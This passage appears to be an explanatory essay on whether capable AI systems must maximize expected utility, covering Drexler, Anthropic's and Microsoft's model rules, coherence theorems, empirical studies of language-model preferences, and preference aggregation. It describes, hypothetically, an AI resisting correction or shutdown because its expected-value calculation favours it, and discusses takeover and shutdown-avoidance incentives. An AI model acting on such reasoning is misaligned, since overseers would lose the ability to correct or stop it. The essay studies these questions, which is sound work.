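A year later, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute objected to the picture of a superintelligent AI as the mind of a rational, utility-directed agent. He thought researchers had taken this picture from an idealized model of human decision makers. He started from the fact that AI developers build systems to perform tasks for people. Building AI systems is itself a collection of tasks, so developers can automate it piece by piece. One system might suggest designs, another train them and a third test the results. The technology could then improve very quickly even if no system ever rewrote itself.

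Drexler called the eventual result comprehensive AI services. Together, the services could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services. A hospital, for example, could use one service to suggest ten possible treatments and others to predict side effects and look for errors, then leave the choice to a doctor. Drexler denied that such a collection would amount to one big agent, since even a group of perfectly rational agents need not act as if it were maximizing a single utility function. Agents would still exist as one kind of product among many.

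The usual reply is that competition favors agents. The writer Gwern Branwen had already made this case in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and gave two reasons. An AI that can act doesn't have to wait for people, so its owner has an economic advantage. It can also learn and reason better, because it can choose which data to look at, how long to think, and which other programs to consult. Karnofsky's tool has to work from a fixed set of data, and if it recommends collecting more, it has to wait until someone does.

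The critics of tools were right on this point. The leading models now work as agents, writing and running software for long periods with little supervision. Drexler was partly right too, because companies sell these agents as services to many customers, who give them separate jobs. Competition explains why a developer would want an AI that can act by itself, but not why anyone would give that AI open-ended goals or authority over everybody else.

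### What Anthropic and Microsoft ask of their models

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, a long document that it uses in training. Anthropic gives the highest priority to what it calls broad safety, which means that Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems during the present period of AI development. If safety conflicts with Claude's other ethical judgments or with being helpful, Claude should generally put safety first.

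Claude takes instructions from three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the companies that build products with Claude (operators), and users. Anthropic generally gets the most trust and users the least, but users have some protections that operators can't remove. Claude should treat instructions it finds in an email or on a web page as information, not orders. It should also care about people who aren't its principals, though it doesn't work for them.

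These rules don't maximize a weighted sum of the principals' utilities. An operator may restrict Claude to questions about cooking, even if a user would gain more from help with her taxes than the operator would lose. But the operator may not have Claude deceive the user in ways that harm her interests, however much the operator would gain.

Anthropic wants Claude to use its own judgment, and Claude may disagree with its principals or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. But Anthropic asks it not to lie to the people responsible for it, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. Suppose Claude thinks that resisting a correction has a 90 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10 percent chance of doing 30 units of harm. The expected value is 9 − 3 = 6, so an AI that maximized expected good would resist. Anthropic asks Claude not to, and admits that this will lead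 to worse outcomes when Claude would have been right. It accepts this because people can't yet verify whether an AI's values and judgment are good enough to trust.

Anthropic does not want Claude to be purely obedient. An AI that behaves well only because it obeys has no other reason to behave well if it stops obeying or has a bad master. Claude should therefore refuse to help with murder or with an illegitimate seizure of power, even by Anthropic. The company expects to let AIs do more on their own as trust in them grows. But it regards giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power, such as that of a sovereign nobody could stop, as a much larger step, and wants to avoid taking it now if possible.

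Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and if it can't finish a task within the rules, it must fail the task rather than look for a way around them. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027.

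## Whether coherence requires maximizing expected utility

If claim 1 is true and capable AIs maximize expected utility, they will tend to resist the correction that Anthropic and Microsoft ask their models to accept. Some critics think anything can be described as maximizing expected utility, so claim 1 doesn't help predict what an AI will do. Others think nobody has proved the claim.

### A utility function for any behavior

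In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at Berkeley, argued that the claim that coherent agents must maximize expected utility is close to empty. For any machine, one can list what it would do in every situation, then define a utility function over whole histories of the world, including the machine's own actions, that gives 1 point for each moment when the machine does what is on the list and 0 otherwise. The machine always gets a perfect score. A robot that only twitches maximizes its function by twitching, and would score lower if it stopped to take over the building.

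The same trick makes the taxi passenger who pays 150 dollars to end up back in Berkeley look coherent. An observer can suppose that she prefers histories that include circular rides, in which case she got what she wanted. If utility functions can rank whole histories, knowing that an AI maximizes expected utility doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

Shah also imagined a world without chance, where an AI can predict everything exactly. People who worry about AI would worry just as much there. But the expected utility theorem would then require little more than transitive preferences, and it would be strange if an AI takeover followed from transitivity.

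He did not conclude that AI is safe. He thought people would probably build AIs with goals, because such AIs are useful, and he accepted that they might well behave as Omohundro described. But the claim that AIs will have goals is a prediction about developers, and he thought readers of Yudkowsky came away believing it followed from the mathematics.

Defenders of the coherence argument replied that it concerns preferences over outcomes, not histories. In Yudkowsky's example, a hospital administrator cares how many people live, not which checks he signs. Likewise, a taxi passenger whose utility depends only on how the world turns out has lost 150 dollars for nothing. Shah agreed, but pointed out that the argument then needs an extra premise, that the agent cares about how the world turns out, and that the conclusion depends mostly on this premise.

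Arbital's point about training is that developers who grade an AI on its results push it to pursue results. This is probably better support for claim 1 than any theorem, and Shah later came to think that this kind of training was likely to produce AIs with goals. But it supports only as much consistency as the grades reward, since training wouldn't be expected to remove inconsistencies that never lower the AI's grade.

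In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) disagreed with Shah's conclusion and defended more of the original argument. AI Impacts (2021), which published the essay, summarized her as arguing that coherence arguments can discourage behavior that they permit. The taxi passenger might love going round in circles. But if she also wants money for dinner, every lap uses up some of it, which gives her a reason to stop. The strength of that reason depends on how often her wishes conflict.

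### What the theorems assume

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, challenged the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* in February 2023. He reviewed the theorems that AI safety writers cite and found none that proves an agent will sometimes act against its own interests unless it can be described as maximizing expected utility.

| Theorem | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
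| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | The four conditions on preferences, with probabilities given | An observer can describe the agent as maximizing expected utility |
| Savage | A similar set of conditions, with no probabilities given | The same, and the observer can work out the agent's probabilities from its preferences |
| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences | If no other policy does better in some circumstances and at least as well in the rest, the agent's policy maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities |

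The first two theorems start from conditions on preferences and don't involve losing money. A separate argument is needed to show that an agent that breaks one of these conditions will suffer for it.

The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky called the real argument for expected utility, does concern avoidable losses. Suppose a good umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, a leaky one is worth 4, and having no umbrella is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. The leaky umbrella is always worse than the good one, so taking it never maximizes expected utility, whatever the chance of rain. The good umbrella is best if the chance of rain is above 50 percent, and no umbrella is best if it is below. But this reasoning starts from the scores 5, 4, 0 and 10. An agent that can't compare some of its options has no such scores, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

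Thornley traced the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which claimed to derive the expected utility theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness.

### The egg and the album

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley showed that an agent can do neither, even though it has to choose something. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may have no preference. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg, just as an extra dollar would settle a choice between two pots of ten dollars. If the dollar doesn't settle it, she has what he calls a preferential gap. No utility function fits her, because the album would have to be worth exactly as much as the egg and exactly as much as the egg plus a dollar.

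She has the egg and the dollar. Someone offers her the album for them, and since she doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, she may accept. Then he offers her the egg alone for the album, and she may accept again. She now has the egg without the dollar, although she knew about both trades in advance and could have kept the dollar too.

Unlike the taxi passenger, she had no preference that required her to make either trade. She can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She turned down A when she traded it for the album, and she likes A-minus less than A, so she keeps the album.

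Thornley proved that the rule never makes her act against her own preferences. Suppose that after giving up A she has to choose between X and Y, and the rule forbids X because she prefers A to X, so she must take Y. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred X to Y. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer A to Y, so everything she could get by giving up A would be worse than A, and she would have foreseen this and kept A. The proof assumes that her preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming, and that she can reason backward from the last one.

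Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps contains an argument meant to show that even this agent can be exploited. It assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still open, not on what the agent turned down earlier. Thornley replied that, whether or not this is a rule of rationality, claim 1 is a prediction about machines. A machine can easily keep a record of what it has turned down, and it has a good reason to. The dispute affects the other conditions too, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

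Thornley's criticism doesn't conflict with Shah's. Even the woman with the egg maximizes some utility function over whole histories, but that version of claim 1 predicts nothing. She is a counterexample to the version that would predict something, which is about utility over outcomes such as eggs and albums.

Incomplete preferences are also a problem for claim 2, because Harsanyi assumed that the decision-maker's preferences are complete. An AI could prefer one option to another only when everyone it serves does, and otherwise have no preference. It would meet the unanimity condition without giving anyone a weight, and with Thornley's rule it could also avoid sure losses. But somebody objects to nearly every real policy, so this AI would have no preference to guide it in most of its decisions.

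In the EA Forum discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, a critic called the title plainly wrong because the theorems exist and bear on whether agents are coherent. Thornley answered that it makes no difference what the theorems are called, because the premise that people need for claim 1 is still unproved. The critic also thought completeness was reasonable and asked for a sensible example of a powerful, economically useful system without it, a request that is harder to dismiss.

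### Whether such an agent would complete its preferences

Thornley had a use for such a system. He proposed giving an AI a preferential gap between being switched off early and being switched off late. In the earlier off-switch example, the designers had to make being switched off exactly as valuable to the AI as finishing its job. A preferential gap doesn't require exact equality. Just as the extra dollar doesn't decide between the egg and the album, a slightly better result from staying on wouldn't make the AI prefer to stay on.

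The proposal prompted a reply from John Wentworth, who had argued four years earlier that incomplete preferences were harmless. Nate Soares had since changed his mind, and Wentworth set out the new argument with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They imagine sharing a pizza, with these utilities for three of the toppings:

| Topping | Lorell | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
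| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Someone occasionally offers Wentworth and Lorell a different pizza, and they take it only if both prefer it. The pair therefore acts like one agent with preferential gaps. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of those. Wentworth vetoes anchovy when they have mushroom, and Lorell vetoes pepperoni when they have anchovy. So they never trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

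They can do better by signing a contract before the offers start. Under the contract, a random draw decides whether Wentworth gives up his veto and whether Lorell gives up his, with the odds set so that they end up with anchovy as often as they would without it. Suppose that without the contract they would end up with mushroom 30 percent of the time, anchovy 30 percent and pepperoni 40 percent. The contract might change this to 20, 30 and 50 percent. Each of them gains a tenth of a point on average, because pepperoni replaces mushroom 10 percent of the time.

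Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them, by changing itself or committing in advance, until a utility function describes it. They write that either incomplete preferences can't make an AI safe or someone has to find a way around this argument. They offer the argument as an intuitive sketch and list its weak points. One is that the two friends ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. Another is that if the friends expected different offers, there might be no odds that both would accept.

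Thornley had already answered part of this in a footnote. The friends trade only when they prefer the new pizza to the one they have, a policy Wentworth had recommended in his earlier essay. Thornley pointed out that this policy causes avoidable losses, because an agent that has A and refuses to trade it for B will miss the chance to trade B for something better than A. Thornley's rule allows trades across a gap, so a single agent with the pair's preferences that knew both offers were coming could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni without filling in any gaps.

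This works when the agent knows what is coming. Wentworth and Lorell's offers are random, and an agent that can't foresee them may trade mushroom for anchovy and then be stuck with it. Thornley argues that losses like these come from ignorance, so they don't show that anything is wrong with the agent's preferences. That is fair if the question is what rationality requires. But a real machine often won't know what comes next, and it would gain on average from something like the contract, so it has a reason to become more like a utility maximizer. How much it would gain, and whether its designers could stop it from making the change, are open questions.

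### Asking language models what they prefer

Researchers have begun to measure how consistent real models are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and told each model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then looked for the set of utilities that best predicted how often the model chose each outcome.

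If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the taxi passenger's. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues also tested gambles. If a model's utility is 10 for one outcome and 0 for another, its utility for an even chance of each should be 5. More capable models came closer to meeting this condition. The pattern also held when the model had to estimate the odds itself. For instance, a model's utility for a Democratic win in the 2028 presidential election was about the average of its utilities for the possible candidates, weighted by the chances it gave each.

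They then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a museum in Boston. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

This is the most direct evidence for claim 1, because consistency increased with capability and nobody had set out to train it. One of the results is evidence against the claim, though Mazeika and colleagues don't present it that way. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fit what economists call a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a reward drops quickly over the first months of delay and slowly after that. People tend to discount future rewards in the same way, and they change their minds as a result.

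Suppose the value of a sum is the number of dollars divided by one plus the number of months until it arrives. Then 100 dollars now is worth more than 150 in a month, which is worth only 75. But 150 dollars in 13 months is worth more than 100 in 12 months (10.7 versus 7.7). An agent with these values would choose to wait for the 150, but a year later it would want to switch to the 100. A trader could charge it a little for each change of mind. More capable models fit this curve more closely, so by this measure they were closer to a familiar human inconsistency.

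### What a forced choice hides

Mazeika and colleagues' best-known finding was that GPT-4o seemed to rate one Japanese life as equal to about ten American lives. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used two rating scales to repeat the comparison between countries. GPT-4o again ranked some countries' lives above others' on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it consistently rated them as equal on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

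Neutral answers are common when researchers allow them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depends. When the researchers asked directly about preferences, the models gave one of these answers 48.2 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model.

A model that can only answer "A" or "B" will look as if it has complete preferences whether or not it does. A neutral answer doesn't settle the question either, because it could mean indifference or a preferential gap. Following Thornley's extra-dollar example, a researcher could test which it is by asking about ten lives in one country and eleven in another, and seeing whether the extra life changes the neutral answer.

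Later studies have mostly confirmed that models avoid cycles in simple choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between portfolios. Their transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to a perfect 1.000 for a large Llama model and OpenAI's frontier models. The models did worst on the condition that adding a third option shouldn't change how the first two compare. This condition is different from the independence condition for lotteries, despite the similar name. All but one of the open-weight models also tended to pick the first option listed.

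Models choose less consistently in moral dilemmas. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) gave five models 12 sets of choices each. Of the 60 results, 36 fit a single ranking of moral principles. Only 8 fit a ranking that the model applied decisively, meaning it chose the same way at least nine times in ten. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, fitting a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and applying it decisively in 6.

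A model that sometimes contradicts itself might still have one utility function and make random errors. Mazeika and colleagues' method assumes this. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. If a model has one ranking and its errors are random, and it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. This test is stricter than counting cycles, because a model that picked A over C only 60 percent of the time would fail it without creating a cycle.

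The models broke the rule too often for random error to explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and option order fixed. In one set of dilemmas about a runaway car, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But between the athlete and the old woman, it strongly favored sacrificing the woman.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may draw on several rankings, each consistent by itself. If it used the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times out of three. On the car dilemmas, the best-fitting number of rankings was about 1 for Gemma 4 31B and nearly 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. They found the same kind of inconsistency when they asked the models which of two cities has more people. That question has a right answer, so some of the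 inconsistency they measured is probably confusion about facts and has little to do with values. The models were also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found the most consistency in large ones.

### Whether the preferences affect what models do

Claim 1 is about behavior, and a model could answer a survey consistently without acting on its answers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first measured each model's utilities for outcomes such as saving a number of lives in a particular country or adopting a policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices.

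Next, they had the models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. They told each model that it was in a competition, and that if its work won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. The model ranked this outcome highly in one version and low in the other. A panel of other models then picked the better piece without knowing which version each came from.

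Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models were capable of better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to try hard, the models' work won 76.8 percent of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so a stated consequence can affect their work. But the detailed rankings from the survey didn't affect how well they worked.

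This is a serious problem for treating the survey results as evidence of goals. An agent that maximized expected utility would work harder for a prize it valued more, if the effort raised its chance of winning and had little downside. The rankings may still matter for other decisions. Many models answered Mazeika and colleagues' question about the painting consistently, but choosing a painting in writing is more like answering a survey than doing a job.

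### The Hot Mess of AI

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes rather than preferences. Capable AIs may fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. To tell these apart, the researchers gave a model the same task repeatedly, at least 30 times in most experiments, and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average.

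Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The extra time that hard questions take doesn't fully explain this, because even among answers to the same question, those with more reasoning than usual were more erratic than those with less, although about equally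 accurate.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their mistakes on easy questions became more consistent, but on the hardest questions the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for before they could reliably take the many steps needed to reach it.

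Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If they are right, one argument for building a single friendly AI first is weaker, because the hostile AI Yudkowsky describes could take over only by following a long plan without drifting from it.

But error-incoherence differs from incoherent preferences. A person can have perfectly consistent preferences and still give a different wrong answer to a hard physics problem every time she tries it. Error-incoherence is also measured as the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1 (both in units of squared error), the share from variance rises from 20 to 50 percent even though the variance has halved. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to each question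 cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers, though an agent usually can't average over actions it has already taken in the world. The tested models date from 2025, and the leading models can now stay on task for much longer.

The tasks also had clear targets, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. Hägele and colleagues think that if developers reward a model for the wrong thing, it will get steadily better at that thing, and consistent errors will come to outweigh random ones.

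## Whether a group's choices must fit together like one person's

Even if every person and the AI maximizes expected utility (claim 1), Harsanyi's theorem supports claim 2 only if everyone agrees on the odds and an AI that chooses for a group should obey independence as a single person would. But people often disagree about the odds, and a group that wants to be fair may want to toss a coin where no coherent person would insist on it.

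### Dividing a cake when people disagree about the weather

Alice is 90 percent sure that it will rain tomorrow, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be sunny. They own a machine that will observe the weather and then divide a cake between them. If each person's utility is their share of the cake, an equal split gives each of them 0.5. The machine could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it rains and to Bob if it is sunny. Based on their own beliefs, each of them expects a utility of 0.9 from this bet. Both prefer it to the equal split, so a machine that respects unanimous preferences must also rank it higher.

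Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what such a machine has to do in general. He looked for plans that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan is better for one person without being worse for another. He proved that every such plan maximizes

w₁ × (Alice's expected utility by her beliefs) + w₂ × (Bob's expected utility by his beliefs)

for some pair of weights. Suppose the weights start out equal. Alice's expected utility is 0.9 times what she gets in rain plus 0.1 times what she gets in sunshine, and Bob's is 0.1 times what he gets in rain plus 0.9 times what he gets in sunshine. Once it rains, the machine can affect only the parts about rain, so it maximizes 0.9 × Alice's share + 0.1 × Bob's share. It acts as if the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's had risen from 1:1 to 9:1, and it gives her the cake. If they make the same forecasts for the next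 day, a second day of rain raises the ratio to 81:1, while a day of sunshine returns it to 1:1.

The machine multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the machine has observed. If everyone has the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal, so the ratio between people's weights never changes and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

A machine with fixed, equal weights would be indifferent about who gets this cake, so it could follow the bet by chance. Critch's own version rules this out. Half a cake is worth 20 to each person and a whole one 30, and they disagree about whether the cake will look red or green to the robot. The bet is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 to each, compared with 20 from an equal split. If Alice has less than a third of the total weight, the robot always gives Bob the whole cake. If she has more than two-thirds, it always gives her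 the whole cake. Anywhere in between, it always splits the cake. Critch proved that every fixed weight, however the robot breaks ties, leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet does.

The weights change according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. It is as if a hidden coin flip had decided whether Alice or Bob was right about the world and also had the correct utility function. Critch calls the coin a fiction, since the color of a cake is not evidence about whose wishes matter. But he suggests that people may experience something like this process when they feel they have answered a moral question by observing the world.

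In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) presented the theorem again and programmed a small example in which an agent crosses a grid representing a frozen lake. One person wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move works. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes one move in five goes astray.

In a run where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each success raised the first person's weight relative to the second's by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. After eight successes the ratio had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned toward goal 1. In the other run, the first move failed. The first person had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover. Anyone who shares such a machine therefore has a strong reason not to be completely certain of anything.

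Desai and colleagues worried that the losing side might want to end the cooperation partway through. They ran 100 simulations from each point along the route to estimate what the loser would still expect to get. In the run where every move worked, the second person's expectations stayed high until the agent changed direction, then fell sharply. So a plan that both people liked at the start can lose one person's support later.

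The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, so it can't guarantee that both people will like the plan even at the start. Critch points out that a machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto optimal. He leaves for later work the problems of ensuring that each side does better than it would without a deal and that nobody gains by exaggerating. He also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had seen a weather report that Alice hadn't, she would do better to learn from him than to bet against him, and Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for the information.

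His aim was practical, since two countries might share a powerful AI if they could agree on how it would settle their conflicts. MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper*, expressed hope that such methods would produce plans that each country would prefer both to a simple compromise and to racing the other.

### When people agree for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob can't both be right to expect 27 each. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever color the cake turns out to be, while an equal split would have produced 40. They agree to the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the odds.

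Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that unanimous agreement carries no weight when it rests on conflicting values and beliefs. In his example, an international organization offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbor. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they hope to modernize and expect it to bring in a flood of foreign goods and ideas. Everyone else wants to keep the old way of life, but they also want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little more convenience.

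In an invented example, the bridge will either transform the country, which is worth 10 to the modernizers and −10 to the traditionalists, or add a little convenience, which is worth 2 to everyone. The modernizers put the chance of transformation at 90 percent, so they value the bridge at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. The traditionalists put the chance at 10 percent, so they value it at 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. Both groups therefore favor the bridge. If both came to believe that the chance was 50 percent, the bridge would be worth 6 to the modernizers and −4 to the traditionalists, and they would no longer agree.

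Mongin argues that anyone who decides for other people needs reasons, and that a bare preference isn't one. The decision-maker therefore has to look at people's reasons for wanting the bridge, and these conflict. Mongin concludes only that their agreement gives the organization no reason to build the bridge, not that the organization should refuse to build it.

*Philippe Mongin*, an article about Mongin's career, gives the more alarming example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Suppose victory is worth 10 and defeat −15, and each side thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning. Each then expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 from the war, so an AI that obeyed the unanimity condition would have to let them fight. But one side will win and the other will lose, so the total is −5, and if both sides agreed on the odds, whatever they were, at least one would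 want peace.

Mongin had also proved that the conditions behind claim 2 conflict once people differ in both their beliefs and their values. Given some technical assumptions, a decision-maker who meets Savage's conditions and respects unanimous preferences has to copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under a stronger version of the unanimity condition, no such decision-maker can exist. Critch's robot avoids the conflict by violating Savage's conditions, since its preference between giving the cake to Alice and giving it to Bob depends on the color it sees. Mongin thought most writers would instead give up the unanimity condition.

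A reply in the comments on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* suggests another solution. Because an AI could estimate the odds better than anyone else, the unanimity condition could apply to what people would want if they knew what the AI knows. Everyone would in effect share the AI's probabilities, so the AI could use fixed weights again. If the robot thought the cake had a 70 percent chance of looking red, it would value the bet at 21 for Alice and 9 for Bob. With equal weights, it would split the cake, for a total of 40, even though both had asked for the bet. Coherent extrapolated volition similarly gives Fred the box that contains the diamond instead of the box he asked for.

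Another of Mongin's examples shows why an AI should look at people's evidence as well as their opinions. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. An observer asks each person whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd (zero counts as even). Both say odd. Someone who drew a black ball would have said even, because the other person probably drew black too. Both must therefore have drawn white, which makes the total two, so the observer knows that their shared answer is wrong.

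This works because everyone knows what is in the urn. Other commenters on Mennen's post doubted that every case would be so simple. One thought the answer might depend on whether people share the same priors, the beliefs they hold before seeing any evidence. Another said that an "accurate" probability makes sense only for things like dice. If Alice and Bob would still disagree after seeing all the same evidence, the AI would have to use its own priors, and it could no longer claim to be merely correcting their mistakes.

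How much people's own beliefs should count depends on why the AI follows their preferences. Two countries deciding whether to share an AI will judge the offer by their own beliefs, so Critch has to use those beliefs too. An AI that already has power and wants to benefit people has much less reason to act on their mistaken beliefs. The philosopher John Broome made a similar distinction in 1991, in a passage reproduced in *Pareto principle*, a page of quotations. He called the unanimity condition an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it connects people's preferences with the general good. He thought preferences could help determine what should happen, and what is good for individuals could determine the general good, but mixing the two was a mistake. Mennen's argument mixes them, because it relies on people's preferences for its authority while the reply about better odds lets the AI overrule those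 preferences for people's own benefit.

### The paperclip agent and the staple agent

Fairness can be a problem for the weighted-sum argument even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper by Desai and colleagues doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal plan, because they often prefer a fairer plan that is worse overall. But a reader commenting on Mennen's post described a case where the fair plan is Pareto-optimal and a coherent AI still has no reason to choose it.

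One agent gets a utility of 1 if 90 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Another has the same preference for staples. If they fight, each has a 30 percent chance of winning, and there is a 40 percent chance that neither gets what it wants. They could instead build one AI and let a coin toss decide which product it makes. Both would accept this, because it gives each an expected utility of 0.5, compared with 0.3 from fighting. Neither would accept an AI that was certain to make the other agent's product, because an expected utility of 0 is worse than fighting.

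An AI that maximizes expected utility can't strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible results, because the utility of a lottery is an average of the utilities of its outcomes. If the AI adds up the two agents' utilities with equal weights, it is indifferent between paperclips, staples and the toss, so even the smallest difference will determine its choice. For example, if the AI is sure it can make paperclips but has only a 99 percent chance of making staples, paperclips score 1, staples 0.99 and the toss 0.995. The AI then makes paperclips every time, and the staple agent can foresee this and will fight.

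In a more ordinary case from the same discussion, six people want the same slice of pie, and the fair solution is to roll a die. If one of them likes pie slightly more than the others do, maximizing the equally weighted sum of their utilities gives that person the slice without a roll.

Some commenters rejected the premise that the AI must leave nobody worse off than they would be without it. A kidnapper who enjoys keeping a slave would be worse off if the AI freed the slave, but few people would object to that. The reader who had proposed the example answered that he was thinking about bargaining, where anyone with the power to stop the project has to find it acceptable. Someone else suggested that people would accept an AI that was going to harm some of them, as long as they couldn't tell in advance whom. But this would have to remain true even after they studied its design. Otherwise,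 people would have a reason to study the design first and try to stop the project if they learned that the AI would harm them.

The best reply to the example was to toss the coin before building the AI. The agents build an AI that maximizes paperclips if the coin lands heads, or one that maximizes staples if it lands tails. Each agent gets its 50 percent chance, and the finished AI is coherent. The same method works for any other odds they agree on.

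The reader who had raised the problem agreed that this works but found it unsatisfying, because the two agents have to choose the lottery themselves and the AI only carries out the result. The AI doesn't represent what they jointly want, which is the lottery itself. The reply's author asked what it means for two agents to "jointly" have preferences.

That question matters because a coherence argument has to show that someone ends up worse off. Neither agent has inconsistent preferences, and neither is worse off for having tossed the coin. The reply therefore preserves claim 2 for the finished AI, but makes that claim uninformative about fairness. After the toss, one agent has all the weight and the other has none, and this is fair because the agents agreed to it. An AI that has to handle new disputes would need a rule for when to hold another toss, and its utility function wouldn't supply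 one.

As with equality, Harsanyi's original condition lets the AI value a fair procedure only if the people it serves value it. A designer might make the AI score paperclips after a fair toss higher than paperclips without one, and this AI could be coherent. But the two agents care only about the final product, so each is indifferent to the toss, and the condition requires the AI to be indifferent too.

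### Multiplying utilities instead of adding them

Some researchers prefer to give up independence. In *Geometric Rationality*, a series of LessWrong posts, Garrabrant (2022) collects methods that multiply quantities where expected utility theory would add them. One of these is Nash bargaining, in which a group chooses the plan with the highest product of its members' expected utilities. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes multiplying utilities as a way of reaching agreement, and adding them as the most commonly accepted method in AI development and several other fields.

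A group that multiplies its agents' expected utilities prefers the coin toss. Guaranteed paperclips score 1 × 0 = 0, and so do guaranteed staples, while the toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The toss scores higher because the group counts each agent's chance of winning before anyone knows the result.

Multiplying utilities also removes the problem of choosing a unit for each person's utility. Suppose option A gives two people utilities of 10 and 1, and option B gives them 4 each. Option A has the higher sum, 11 to 8, but option B has the higher product, 16 to 10. If the second person's utilities all triple, option B now has the higher sum, 16 to 13, and still has the higher product, 48 to 30.

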